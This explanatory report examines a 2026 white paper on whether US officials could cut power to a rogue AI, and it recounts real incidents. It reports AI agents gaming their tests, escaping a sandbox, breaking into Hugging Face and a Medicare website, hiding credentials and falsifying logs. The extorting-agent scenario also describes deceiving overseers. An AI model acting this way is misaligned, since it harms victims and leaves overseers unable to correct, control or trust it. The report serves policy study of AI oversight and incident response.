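# Why US authorities cannot count on cutting power to stop a rogue AI: the Brown University white paper of October 2026

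## What the white paper claims and what it covers

The central claim of *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, is that no federal or state official could both quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a rogue AI in the United States, even if that were the only way left to stop it. A "rogue AI" is an AI system acting outside the control of those who run it. The Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University published the white paper on October 28, 2026. The paper checks the common assurance that someone can always unplug such a system against US law and the way data centers get their power.

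Colgan and colleagues doubt that officials could find the right building, obtain a valid order, get someone to carry it out and see the computers stop soon enough for the order to be useful. Their claim is mostly about authority and time, since an electrician can open a breaker at any hour.

Jeff Colgan, the lead author, is a political scientist who directs the lab and usually writes about climate and energy. In February The Brown Daily Herald (2026) covered a paper on "climate realism" that he wrote with Federica Genovese of Oxford. The contributors are Max Bradley, a postdoctoral researcher at the lab, Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Most of the group's expertise is in politics and energy, which is relevant because responding to a rogue AI after prevention has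 failed is partly a matter of buildings, contracts and wires. Five months before the white paper, Gruetzemacher (2026) complained in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that writing on loss of control dealt almost exclusively with prevention and with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Colgan and colleagues call their work a diagnosis rather than a proposal. They ask when anyone would want a power shutdown, how an order for one could fail today, and why the policies now under discussion would not close the gaps. An appendix lists the research they think would settle the remaining uncertainties.

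### What counts as loss of control

The white paper takes its definition of loss of control from RAND, a nonprofit research organization. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

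Colgan and colleagues distinguish a rogue AI from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary system failure, because in both of those cases the authorities can order an owner to act. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the police can arrest the criminal and the provider can close the account. If a hospital's scheduling software crashes, the hospital or its supplier can switch it off. But when a system has escaped control, the company nominally in charge may not know what it is doing, or may know and be unable to stop it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, instead sorts harms by intention, with misuse among the intentional harms and AI failures and failures of human oversight among the unintentional ones. Intention matters for assigning blame, but asking who would obey an order is more useful for stopping a running program.

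There is no agreed definition of loss of control, and the choice of definition affects whether cutting power makes sense as a response. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on whether people can regain control once they have lost it. The International AI Safety Report describes systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which leaves room for recovery. (Both texts appear in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025).) Under the first definition, an emergency power cut is nearly useless by definition. RAND's definition leaves open whether people can regain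 control, and a paper about cutting power needs a definition that allows for that possibility.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold, graded by how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. Deviation covers harm or inconvenience that is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, possibly very costly, but still possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and their example is human extinction. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases where it is "impossible". The situation Colgan and colleagues consider falls in the bounded category, where an expensive and clumsy measure might still be justified.

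Someone also has to decide when an emergency has begun. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. One definition that Stix and colleagues collected, from a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that covers many ordinary software faults, and Stix and colleagues warn that loose definitions encourage false alarms. Under a very strict definition, an official who waited for proof that control was permanently lost would act too late.

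### From the model to the meter

Several parties stand between a trained model and its power supply. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that runs it for some purpose. Training produces a file of numbers called the weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The developer and deployer are often the same company, as when OpenAI runs ChatGPT, but they can also be two companies connected only by a license, which may give the developer no technical means of stopping what the deployer has built. Many deployers now run agents, AI systems that take actions on computers over many steps without a person approving each one.

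A deployer can own its machines, rent them from a cloud provider, or install them in a colocation data center, where the building's owner rents space, power and cooling to several companies that run their own computers. The owner can ordinarily see little of what the tenants' machines are computing. The tenants also share an electrical supply, so if the utility cut power to one, the others would lose it too. Colgan and colleagues describe cutting the power as the least precise and costliest response, and they put it last on a ladder of six.

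A utility delivers power to the customer, and a grid operator balances supply and demand across a region. PJM Interconnection, the biggest US grid operator, covers much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Rust Belt, as Spotlight PA (2026) reported. Special grid rules apply to customers that draw enough electricity to affect that balance, which the industry calls large loads. Data centers easily qualify. One hyperscale data center, the largest kind, can use more electricity than 80,000 households, according to Vanderbilt University's *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026). The average US household draws a little over a kilowatt, so that is roughly 100 megawatts.

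A Reuters report, reproduced in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*, describes a PJM proposal for days when the power supply runs dangerously low. PJM would notify the utilities, which would reduce or transfer the demand of data centers and other large users, and the data centers would switch to their backup generators. The proposal is meant to free electricity for everyone else, and it works because the computers can keep running without the grid. An official who wanted to stop the computers would also have to disable their backup power, meaning the on-site batteries and generators that the owner bought to keep them running when the grid connection is lost.

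Some sites barely need utility power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge's count of 12 projects powered mainly on site, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. A grid operator has little or nothing to disconnect at such a site. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on diesel generators.

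### Where the paper draws its limits

Colgan and colleagues consider only US domestic authority over the facilities where developers or other deployers serve American frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Serving a model means running it in active use after training. This limit matters a great deal because serving a model takes far less computing power than training it.

Training sites are hard to hide. A magazine article in the AI Incident Database describes Colossus, the data center where xAI trains its Grok models, as a white-walled hangar bigger than a dozen football fields. To start it quickly, xAI set up as many as 35 gas turbines, each about the size of a railcar. At full capacity, the data center would use as much power in a year as 200,000 homes. Anyone looking for where a frontier model could have been trained has only a short list of such buildings to check.

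All the copies of a popular model together may fill many data centers, because millions of people use them at once, but a single copy needs only enough machines to hold the weights and compute with them. Those machines may take up a modest part of one tenant's space in a shared building. Colgan and colleagues therefore describe the sites that could run a rogue system as more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. A regulator who watched only the largest electricity customers could know every training site in the country and still miss the building where a rogue system was running.

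The paper leaves out international coordination, controls in the model itself (such as training it to accept shutdown) and the general security of the grid. Leaving out international coordination matters most, because an American power cut cannot stop an agent that has reached computers abroad. Colgan and colleagues list this among the reasons disconnection could fail. In a footnote, they also set aside some agents that they write seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. Cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

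These limits make the paper's claim narrower, but in one respect stronger. The paper excludes foreign computers and fast-copying agents, which leaves systems in the United States that stay where they are, at least for a while. Those are fairly favorable cases for cutting the power, yet Colgan and colleagues conclude that the authorities would still be too slow. They limit this conclusion to the much larger range of situations in which officials would still feel bound by the law, and allow that in a civilizational emergency people might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles.

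### The argument and its five failure modes

Colgan and colleagues make a three-part argument, starting with when anyone would want to cut the power. They have in mind a middle range of cases, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut down the software. In a milder case, someone would simply switch the program off. They add that when companies refuse to stop a system themselves, the authorities' most realistic option is a court order, and that disconnection from the grid is "at best a weak backstop".

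The second part of the white paper lists five ways in which a shutdown order could fail today. The summary highlights the difficulty of physically locating the agent, the on-site backup power that kept data centers running in two recent events, and legal and institutional uncertainties about who may order what, and how fast. A legislature can close gaps in the law, but backup generators would still start and investigators would still have to locate the agent.

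Finding the address of the building where an agent is running is difficult. Victims see only the agent's effects, such as a strange login or a payment request, and investigators have to start from a network address. That network address may belong to a relay, or to another victim's computer that the agent has taken over. If it belongs to a cloud provider, the provider's records may link it to a customer's account, and the account to a particular machine. Investigators must then find out which building houses the machine before a utility can disconnect that building. Each step can require cooperation from a different company, and some companies will want a court order first. An agent can also make itself harder to trace. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. The deployer's own list of what it is running may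 therefore be incomplete.

A rogue AI may also be running in more than one building. Seven weeks before the white paper, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) pointed out that companies can turn off individual servers, but that very powerful systems run across multiple computers and cannot be shut off at a single point. Models with publicly downloadable weights add another difficulty because people can run and modify them with little oversight. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments share more information, including by tracking computing resources, and warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Tracking computing resources would shorten the search for a rogue system if it included the smaller sites that can run one.

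The first part of the white paper assumes identifiable hardware, while the second lists location among the failures. The two are consistent if "identifiable" means that an investigation could find the building, given time. The length of the search then matters most, because an agent still at large can keep spreading until it is found.

The third part concerns proposed remedies. After AI models broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democrat from California, called the incidents warning shots and argued that it was time for a kill switch. The term covers any means of stopping an AI system on command, whether in software, law or hardware. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Even if Congress named an official to give the order, that official would still need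 to know which building to call, whether the utility must obey, and what to do about the generators.

### Reception

Robinson Meyer, executive editor of the energy and climate outlet Heatmap News, gave the paper its first press coverage on the day it was published. In *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), Meyer described the problem as primarily legal, with technical issues that could also interfere. He wrote that the rules of the power grid do not provide for the sudden, urgent disconnection of an industrial facility, and that their drafters did not have in mind an autonomous process inside a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away. A court order might come eventually, he wrote, but perhaps slowly enough for the agent to copy itself first.

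This is a fair account of the headline claim, though "primarily legal" understates the physical obstacles. In the ladder they set out, Colgan and colleagues attribute the failure of grid disconnection to backup power and to computers outside US jurisdiction. Faster legal procedures would do nothing about backup power and would help little with computers outside US jurisdiction.

The paper seems to have drawn little public comment and no published rebuttal. The closest thing to an opposing view is *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, which appeared in Tech Policy Press a week later but was not a reply. In it, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) rejected the warnings that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human-level abilities, will arrive by the end of the decade, go rogue and perhaps destroy humanity. They consider the reckless expansion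 of computing in the race to build AGI the bigger threat. If they are right, the extreme cases deserve less government attention than they now get. But the white paper's argument does not depend on a machine that powerful, because a moderately capable agent that its deployer cannot stop is enough to raise the question of who may cut the power, and how quickly.

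## The paper's example: an extorting agent in a rented data center

Before anyone asked a utility to disconnect a data center, people closer to the AI would have other ways to stop it. Colgan and colleagues arrange the options in an escalation ladder of six rungs, from the companies that build and run the system to the electrical grid. The second rung includes credentials, which are the passwords, digital keys and accounts that let a program into other systems. The fifth includes transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and internet exchanges, where networks connect to one another.

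| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network, or canceling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
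| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has lost control of its own systems; a court order could help but takes time |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from the network | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection can spoil the effort, and the legal powers are untested or fit badly |
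| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the computers running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Disconnection from the grid comes last because it is imprecise and damaging. Canceling a password closes one account, and a data center operator can usually switch off one tenant's machines and leave the others running. If officials cut a shared building's power and disabled the backup as well, companies with no connection to the rogue AI would also lose the use of their computers, and one of those companies might store a hospital's records.

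The people closest to the AI also know the most about it. An engineer at the developer might notice strange behavior and act on it the same day. A utility dispatcher would know only that a large customer was paying its bills, so someone else would have to explain what the customer's computers were doing and why that justified cutting its power. Each step away from the AI adds people to convince and makes it more likely that a legal order will be needed.

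Companies are already working on the early steps. Axios reported in September that they were experimenting with layered defenses to detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources the agents need. These defenses work only if the company is willing and still able to use them.

Gruetzemacher proposes a different scheme, which matches the response to the severity of the incident instead of waiting for milder measures to fail. For an AI that deliberately works against human control, the scheme has three classes of response. The mildest covers closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The middle class includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing infrastructure. Shutting down power belongs to the most severe class, in which the authorities accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome.

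Colgan and colleagues discuss cutting the power in much milder cases than Gruetzemacher does, but most of this apparent disagreement comes from a difference in scale. Gruetzemacher is discussing infrastructure on which whole populations depend, and warns that losing it could directly affect life-support equipment. Disconnecting one building is closer to denying the AI computing infrastructure, which Gruetzemacher's scheme allows in its middle class of cases.

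### A licensed model on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues' example begins with an ordinary business arrangement. A developer licenses a closed frontier model, one whose weights it does not publish, for private deployment. A mid-sized firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular purpose) to produce an agent for commercial cyber operations, which might include breaking into clients' networks at their request to find weaknesses. The firm runs the agent on capacity it leases in a colocation data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the finished agent or the hardware.

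Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of the systems it can access. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders do. Throughout, it gives the firm false logs of its activity, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

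None of this requires superhuman intelligence. Much of the danger comes from the break-in training, network connection and good reputation with suppliers that the firm has given the agent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that companies concentrate on these external factors, because researchers still understand too little about how an AI's capabilities and inclinations lead to loss of control. Among other measures, they suggest the old security principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the permissions it needs for its task. That rule would have made it harder for the agent to open accounts in the firm's name, but it might also have made the agent a worse product, since a cyber agent needs fairly broad access to do its job.

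### Who could stop the agent

The firm should be the first to notice, but it relies on logs that the agent has falsified. The developer is even less likely to notice, because it does not run the agent. Somani and colleagues found that current detection methods depend on tests before deployment and on monitoring by developers, with little checking by independent evaluators, and that models may behave differently in tests than in use. In this example, the developer's tests are an even weaker guide to the agent's behavior, because they covered the model it licensed out, which the firm has since retrained for cyber operations.

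Detection can fail even at much larger companies. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, Anthropic found three break-ins by its Claude models when it reviewed its past security tests after the OpenAI incident became known. A mid-sized firm would probably do no better, and the first warning would most likely come from a victim.

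Once a victim has complained, people can start canceling credentials. The hospital can close the accounts it has found, and cloud providers can suspend those the agent opened in the firm's name. Colgan and colleagues mark this rung as failing because nobody knows about all of the agent's accounts. The failure is only partial, though, since a hospital that has found the intrusion may care most about shutting the agent out of its own network.

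The developer cannot shut down the model because it does not run on the developer's servers. If the developer had hosted the model and sold access over the internet, it could have cut off the firm's access. Under this license it can only terminate the contract, which will not stop the program. The agent did not cause this problem, since the two companies agreed to the license before the agent existed. A license that required a remote shutdown mechanism might have prevented it. Congress could require such a mechanism by law, and a bill now before it, the AI Kill Switch Act, may or may not apply to a firm like this one, depending on which companies it covers.

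In the ladder, Colgan and colleagues name the deployer only under detection. This is an odd gap, because the deploying firm has the most direct control over the machines and could shut them down remotely or send someone to the building to do it. If a hospital or the FBI convinced the firm that its logs were false, the firm could end the incident within the hour. The emergency continues only if the firm disbelieves the warning, finds that the agent has locked it out of its own machines, or refuses to act. It might refuse because the agent earns most of the firm's revenue, or because a shutdown would look like an admission of liability.

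The data center operator could act next. It controls the power to the leased machines and does not need to understand the AI to switch them off. If it holds back, the most likely reason is caution, because it has a contract to keep a paying tenant running and the complaint comes from strangers about a program it cannot inspect. The tenant's own records also show normal operation. Many operators would ask for a court order first, which takes time. Of the six rungs, this one still looks the most promising in the example, because the operator can cut the agent's power without cutting the neighbors' and does not have to rely on software the agent might have tampered with.

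Officials who could not persuade the operator might instead order network companies to cut the connection. The agent would keep running but could no longer reach its victims from that building. Data centers usually buy connections from several carriers so that one broken cable does not take them offline, so officials would have to reach every carrier. Cutting off the whole building would hurt the other tenants about as much as a power cut, since their customers could not reach their servers.

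If the utility opens the breaker, the batteries and generators take over, and in a colocation data center these ordinarily belong to the operator. A cooperative operator could switch off the firm's machines without the utility's help. If the operator refused, cutting the power would achieve little until the fuel ran out or officials entered the building, and those officials could switch off the machines themselves. A power cut therefore adds very little in this example, though it would be more useful at a site with weak backup power and an operator who couldn't be reached.

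Even a successful power cut would only pause the incident. Gruetzemacher separates containing an AI from neutralizing the threat, and warns that relaxing containment too early would put responders back where they started. Someone would have to remove the agent from the firm's machines before the power came back. Investigators would also have to find and close the accounts it had opened elsewhere.

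### Four ways for the earlier rungs to fail

Colgan and colleagues describe four ways in which the earlier rungs could fail and leave the grid as the remaining option:

- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act, because the AI system is operating autonomously.
- The system is compromised, and its own credentials and monitoring work against the people who rely on them.
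- Nobody can agree quickly enough that the AI has crossed the threshold into loss of control.

Agreement can be slow even without a technical fault. In the example, a hospital sees one intrusion and a utility sees another, while the firm sees clean logs and the developer sees a customer in good standing. No official has an agreed threshold to apply to these facts. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practice them regularly. This would help within the developer's own organization, but it would do less for a landlord or a utility that has never thought it had a part in AI safety. Plans for legal kill switches have the same weakness. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be legitimate.

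A single failure may be enough to block a rung, but in the worst case all four occur together. If each occurred in one incident in five and they were independent, all four would coincide in only one incident in 625.

Colgan and colleagues reject the assumption of independence. A capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. It could tamper with the computer systems that would carry out the order, or give its deployer false monitoring data so that nobody concluded anything was wrong. The failures would then have a common cause, and the chance of seeing all of them would depend on how often an agent managed to bring them about. If that happened in one incident in twenty, the four would coincide about thirty times as often as under independence. (The figures are only illustrations, since nobody has data from which to estimate the real ones.)

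This strong argument applies to layered defenses generally. Several mediocre safeguards can add up to good protection if they fail separately, but an adversary has every reason to make them fail together. For similar reasons, Gruetzemacher treats accidental and adversarial loss of control differently. An accident, such as several automated systems driving one another out of control, ends when someone breaks the connection between them, so an automatic circuit breaker like the halts used in stock trading may be enough. An adversary adapts to the response, so Gruetzemacher recommends planned escalation for that case. People have to authorize that escalation deliberately, and unfortunately, slow agreement delays the authorization.

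The extortion example supports the argument only in part. The agent falsifies the logs and multiplies its credentials, and its access to hospitals would give it leverage if it turned to coercion. But a license prevents the developer from acting, and the operator's caution and the officials' confusion would exist even if the program were much simpler. This makes the scenario more plausible, since the agent has less to arrange. It also makes some of the remedies fairly easy to carry out, because a contract or an emergency contact list is easier to change than the behavior of a capable AI.

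### Is the agent still "moderately dangerous"?

Colgan and colleagues call the system they have in mind "moderately dangerous" in their summary and "moderately capable" in the body of the paper. These terms aren't interchangeable, because how dangerous an agent is also depends on what it can access. A brilliant agent without a network connection could be far less dangerous than a middling one with access to a hospital's systems.

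Stix and colleagues draw a rough line, at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, between deviation, which is relatively easy to contain, and the more dangerous bounded loss of control. They took the figure from a 2011 risk assessment led by the Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation.

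If the agent reached 300 organizations, an average loss of about $4.7 million would put the incident over the threshold. A large hospital system could plausibly lose that much through payments, repairs and canceled appointments, but a small company probably would not. The 2011 assessment set a much lower threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. That is about $330,000 per organization, so the incident could become a national-level event much sooner if the agent interfered with the utilities' equipment.

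Most writing on loss of control concerns far larger catastrophes. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The smallest came to about $30 billion, or $100 million for each of the 300 organizations, and four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The extorting agent's consequences therefore place it in the middle range, which most of the literature has overlooked, though probably near the lower edge. Money is a crude measure, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. Officials would probably give more weight to a few deaths in a hospital than to the total of the false consulting fees.

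The agent's abilities are harder to fit into the middle range. Falsifying one firm's logs and opening accounts in its name might count as moderate. Manipulating the developer, the data center operator and the responsible officials within the same few weeks would take much more ability. An agent that could do all that might well be able to move to other computers too, which would put it among the fast-copying agents that Colgan and colleagues leave out. A power cut is therefore worth attempting only against an agent that can defeat the first five rungs but cannot move to computers outside the data center in time.

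Such an agent is possible, because a frontier model needs specialized hardware that hospitals and utilities seldom own in quantity. Access to hundreds of networks therefore does not give the agent hundreds of places to run. The example is weakest where it also gives the agent a verified billing relationship and a stream of payments, since a customer with those can rent computers elsewhere. The more of the four failures one attributes to the agent's cunning, the harder it is to believe it would stay where it was. The case for a power cut is strongest when the license, the cautious operator and the slow officials cause most of the trouble.

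### Why the paper chooses the middle of the range

Heatmap News's version of the popular question about pulling the plug covers everything from an agent that threatens hospitals and flights to one that threatens all of humanity. Colgan and colleagues do not base their argument on the most extreme cases, because the law might not stop anyone from acting in them. A governor who believed that millions of lives were at stake would probably send the police into the data center and argue about authority afterward. In mild cases, where a system cannot hide its activity or keep secret accounts, the early rungs are enough.

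In between, the harm is serious enough that officials want the agent stopped, but not serious enough for a utility executive to risk a lawsuit or for a judge to excuse officers who entered a private building without an order. Side effects also matter more, because a power cut that would be justified to prevent a catastrophe may harm other tenants more than the agent is harming its victims. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorize drastic shutdowns when they know the resulting harm will be manageable. For a shared data center, that would mean finding out in advance which tenants could not tolerate an outage.

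The exception for civilizational emergencies would apply only if officials recognized the emergency, and their only evidence might be scattered intrusions and logs that show nothing wrong. Until they agreed that it was an emergency, they would probably treat the incident as a moderate one and follow the usual procedures. A catastrophe that develops gradually also passes through the middle range first, while it is still comparatively easy to stop. The legal delays that concern Colgan and colleagues could therefore matter even in cases that end up far outside the middle range.

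## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had set them hacking exercises and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Some of the exercises seem to have been unsolvable. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, found one another through an improvised message board, and attacked Hugging Face because they expected it to hold material about the test.

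According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The scorer made no such check, as OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the break-in did not improve their scores.

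This was a fairly easy case for the escalation ladder of Colgan and colleagues. A single company had trained the models and was running them on machines it controlled, and it wanted them stopped once it understood what was happening.

### Eight days from break-in to alert

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

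| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service; OpenAI takes it offline and cancels the agents' credentials |
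| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another monitoring alert over the agents' activity comes at 12:03; responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
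| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |
| July 23 | OpenAI has shut down the known runs of the main model's family and locked the weights |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down |

OpenAI had three chances to intervene before anyone outside the company was harmed. The team that noticed the message board in May did not get the news to the people who later led the response. In June, the on-call staff traced the alert to the hacking test but saw no reason to end the test. In July, the responders repaired the damaged service and canceled the stolen access, but the tests were running again two days later. OpenAI has since admitted that weak escalation contributed to the incident and that some signals should have prompted an earlier response.

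Colgan and colleagues list slow agreement as one way the early rungs can fail. This happened at OpenAI within a single company, without the agents having to deceive anyone. Staff needed some confidence to call the strange behavior they had seen an emergency, because the test was designed to produce aggressive behavior.

The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face was the first to notice, early the following week, when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several signals. Its staff then had to reconstruct what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on Hugging Face's own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of days.

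At that point Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not which model was behind them. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The programmer Simon Willison, recounting an OpenAI conference talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), wrote that Hugging Face had already canceled the credentials because the intruders had used them in the attack. OpenAI adds that Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had every reason to cooperate, but each had only part of the evidence, and they did not connect it until OpenAI happened to ask for the cancellation. A police officer starting from a victim's complaint would probably have taken longer to make the connection.

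Reuters put OpenAI's delay at nearly a week, which is right if counted from the end of the break-in. OpenAI received an alert eight days after the break-in began on July 11 and understood it a day later.

### Who stopped the agents

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting the agents and stopping them on its own systems. Hugging Face stopped them by closing the flaws they had used, revoking the stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. But the attack may already have been fading by then, because many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and the METR researchers did not know why.

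A victim can only shut attackers out of its own systems. The agents were still running at OpenAI, and between July 13 and July 19 agents attacked the company's internal networks. On July 19, agents based on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. This illustrates Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing an AI and neutralizing the threat. OpenAI had expelled the agents on July 5 but had not found everything they could use to get back in.

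According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns on July 19. The secrets included credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI describes no attempt to use these credentials to stop the tool from detecting the agents' activity. If an agent had disabled detection, the company could have lost the source of its alerts in the middle of the response.

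Once OpenAI acted, it had many ways to contain the models. Responders ended the tests and blocked new ones from starting, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. Later the company moved the main model's weights into restricted storage, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of that model. Even with complete authority over its own machines, OpenAI did not find the last running version until July 29, ten days after the alert. A firm whose agent has been renting servers in its name would probably find it harder to be sure what was still running.

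In the extorting-agent example, a license denies the developer access to the finished agent and the hardware. In July, OpenAI held the weights and could end any run it could find. The agents placed small programs on other companies' machines, but nothing in OpenAI's technical report suggests that they copied a model's weights out of the company. Without the models, those programs would have received no instructions. OpenAI was also willing to delay its own work as a precaution. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI did not need a utility to cut the power, and before July 19 nobody at the company would have known to request a power cut.

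The agents were also less deceptive toward people than the fictional one. They did try to falsify records of their own actions, because they mistakenly believed the scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors rely on, and that there was little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different sets of runs or different copies of the logs. An agent that falsifies its logs to keep its owner calm would need much the same skill, but would use it to deceive the owner instead of a scorer.

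OpenAI cautions against reading too much into the incident, mainly because its customers' products have safeguards that these models lacked. When it repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. That result is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about laboratories, where companies run their newest models first and, in tests like this one, with the fewest restraints.

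### The Medicare breach and the eighty-three days before notice

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, but nobody knew about an attack in Australia when it happened. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, after failing to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

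OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

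The first notice came 83 days after the breach. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and for the other 29 it knew but had not yet told the victim. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, but the second depended on somebody at OpenAI deciding whom to contact, and a list of government emergency numbers would have shortened it more than any new technology. The government's own nine-day delay suggests that it needed such a list too.

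Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations in September. He complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. The headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) mentions three other government systems that the agents may have compromised. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the access and for how it handled the response.

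The direct harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or kept a way back in. But by the time any official heard of the incident, there was nothing left to stop, and the ladder cannot help a government that learns of an incident twelve weeks late. Hugging Face had reported the attack on its own systems to law enforcement within days, because it had caught the intruders itself. OpenAI's technical report gives no date on which the company told any authority about the Hugging Face attack. In both cases officials depended on a company choosing to report the incident, one of the gaps that supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act could cite when the bill followed.

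### What companies were building by September 2026

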